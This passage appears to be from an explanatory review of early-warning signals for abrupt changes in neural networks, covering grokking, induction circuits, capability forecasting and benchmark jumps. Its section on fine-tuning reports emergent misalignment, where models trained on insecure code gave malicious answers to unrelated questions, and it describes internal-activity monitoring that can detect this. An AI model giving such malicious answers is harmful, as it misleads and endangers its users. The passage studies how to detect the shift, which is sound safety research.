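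The alarm is of little use for predicting when the network will grok, though. On a task that involved counting open brackets, three networks with the same learning rate all triggered the alarm at step 200, but grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu reports that the lead time rises slightly faster than in proportion to the time of grokking, with exponents of 1.13 to 1.27. But an alarm that always sounded at step 1,000 would show a similar pattern. Its lead would be 1,000 steps for a network that grokked at step 2,000 and 99,000 for one that grokked at step 100,000, which gives an exponent of about 1.17. In Xu's earlier work on arithmetic, curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, so an alarm triggered by a tenfold rise could easily be false.

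Another of Xu's signals was a change in how the weights moved, which became less concentrated in a single direction. This happened before grokking on the bracket task but after it on SCAN. At the highest learning rate on the bracket task, test accuracy crossed 98% more than 80 times in a run, which resembles the flickering that ecologists sometimes treat as a warning. One network first reached 98% at step 900 but did not stay there for three consecutive checks until step 11,900.

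In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly a network's internal activity was spread over different directions, from 0 (all in one direction) to 1 (perfectly even). In ten runs of a one-layer transformer, this measure fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before grokking (delayed generalisation). Preventing the fall delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. But the measure also fell in another type of network that never grokked. Using a formula for the time remaining until grokking, the team forecast it 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95% interval of ±6,000 steps.

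*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests early warnings of *induction*, a language model's ability to continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. One warning is the appearance of a circuit that looks back at the previous word or word fragment. In 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting point, this circuit appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction. A rule based on the training loss was equally good at ranking the networks by when induction appeared, but its median lead was only 50 steps. Many studies report only the correlation between a signal and an event, which can't show this difference in lead time.

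The experiment also included networks that could never learn induction, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of these set off a false alarm. A later test used an artificial language in which looking back at the previous word was useful for a reason other than induction. The circuit formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, and each set off a false alarm. Requiring an early trace of the behaviour as well as the circuit eliminated these false alarms. A more general signal, which needed no knowledge of the task, had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on fresh runs. It had mostly been detecting the researcher's changes to the training.

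| Signal | Network | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature (bracket task) | 150,000 parameters | 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking |
| Curvature (arithmetic) | 290,000 parameters | 600 to 1,600 steps before |
| Curvature (SCAN) | 1.5 million parameters | 800 to 112,000 steps before |
| Concentration of internal activity | One-layer transformer | About 1,020 steps before |
| Size of weights | Various | Usually during or after |
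| Previous-word circuit | Two-layer transformer | 825 to 1,125 steps before induction |
| Fall in training loss | Two-layer transformer | About 50 steps before induction |

These networks are tiny by current standards. The circuit also appeared before induction in published copies of larger models, with up to about a billion parameters, but their developers had saved copies at widely spaced points in training, and there was usually only one run of each design.

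A network can also lose an ability abruptly. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two networks far past grokking. The networks' accuracy on new examples fell back to chance while their training accuracy stayed perfect. The change left unusual patterns in the weights, which the researchers could detect without test data. A developer who stopped monitoring once a network had grokked would miss this collapse.

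### Misalignment during fine-tuning

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model by training it further on a narrow set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Fine-tuning took about 40 steps. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, its answers were about as well aligned through step 8 as those of a copy trained on secure code, then deteriorated sharply. By step 8 it had learned 93% of the coding task. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, when the model had learned an average of 93% of the task.

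Learning the task therefore came before misalignment, but it isn't a reliable warning, since only two of the 12 models consistently became misaligned. It is still a reason to stop early, because further training adds little skill. The researchers saved only about eight copies per run, far too few to estimate a trend in autocorrelation. They also defined the last safe copy as the last one without a statistically significant difference, so even gradual deterioration would appear to start at a particular step.

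Some evidence suggests that the change is gradual. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment in models of up to 32 billion parameters mostly increased with the logarithm of the reduction in training loss. The study compared the final results of different runs, so it did not follow the change step by step. The two studies could still agree. If each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, a late reduction from 0.02 to 0.01 adds as much as an early one from 2 to 1, even though it hardly improves the model's coding.

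A sudden jump in a training measurement can also have an ordinary cause, such as a change in the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the size of the updates to a 14-billion-parameter model spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, when the researchers switched the data from risky financial advice to safe advice and back again. The spikes did not predict a change in the model.

Examining a model's internal activity may give an earlier warning than questioning it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Sometimes the pattern showed that a training procedure would cause misalignment when the model's sampled answers did not yet show it. This result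 compares two tests and doesn't measure the warning time in training steps. The researchers found the pattern by comparing models before and after they became misaligned, so it may not reveal a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen yet.

### A series of different models

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can work out how to complete unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard software.

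Three scores contain only two pairs of neighbouring values, too few to show whether autocorrelation is rising. More frequent releases would not solve the problem, because each new model may have a different design, different training data and more computing power, so its score would describe a different system from the last one. The theory also requires a system that drifts slowly and returns to a stable state after a disturbance. The scores have no stable state to return to, and models change through new designs rather than slow drift.

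The variance would also be misleading, because it increases as scores rise from zero, whether or not a jump is coming. On a hypothetical test of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points between repeated tests. At a success rate of 30%, it would be about 4.6 points. Changes in the test software can matter even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one version of the software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used features designed by OpenAI.

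Pass-or-fail scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. If a model's reliability on each step improves from 80% to 95%, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 11% to 60%.

### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning smaller models

Small models can help predict an ability that has not yet appeared in larger ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied tasks on which weak models do no better than chance. Fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. They measured this shift and extrapolated the trend to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, in models given only a few examples in the prompt.

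They described a model's general ability by its pretraining loss *L*, its error in predicting text before any fine-tuning. Performance stays at a floor *B* until *L* drops below a threshold *E*, then rises in a straight line:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

The researchers estimated *A*, *B*, *k*, α and *C* from copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved during its training. They then set *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt and compared the predicted threshold with the real one in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The prediction was close on all four tasks. By leaving out the most capable copies, they found how early they could have made the prediction.

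| Test | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

A lead of 4.3 times means the ability first appeared in a model trained with 4.3 times as much computing power as the best model used for the forecast. If a developer's training compute quadrupled every year, that lead would give just over a year's warning, and a lead of 1.9 times would give less than six months. Snell and colleagues note that forecasts of abilities that have already begun to appear have worked across a thousandfold increase in compute.

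The larger models already existed, so these were tests in hindsight. The researchers also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult set of programming problems that the Llama 2 models almost always failed. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion.

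The method needs a training set for the ability being forecast. For a dangerous capability, the developer might have to collect examples of what it wants to prevent and teach a model to do it. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for agents that must combine many skills, and that its forecasts may not carry over to models with a different design or training method.
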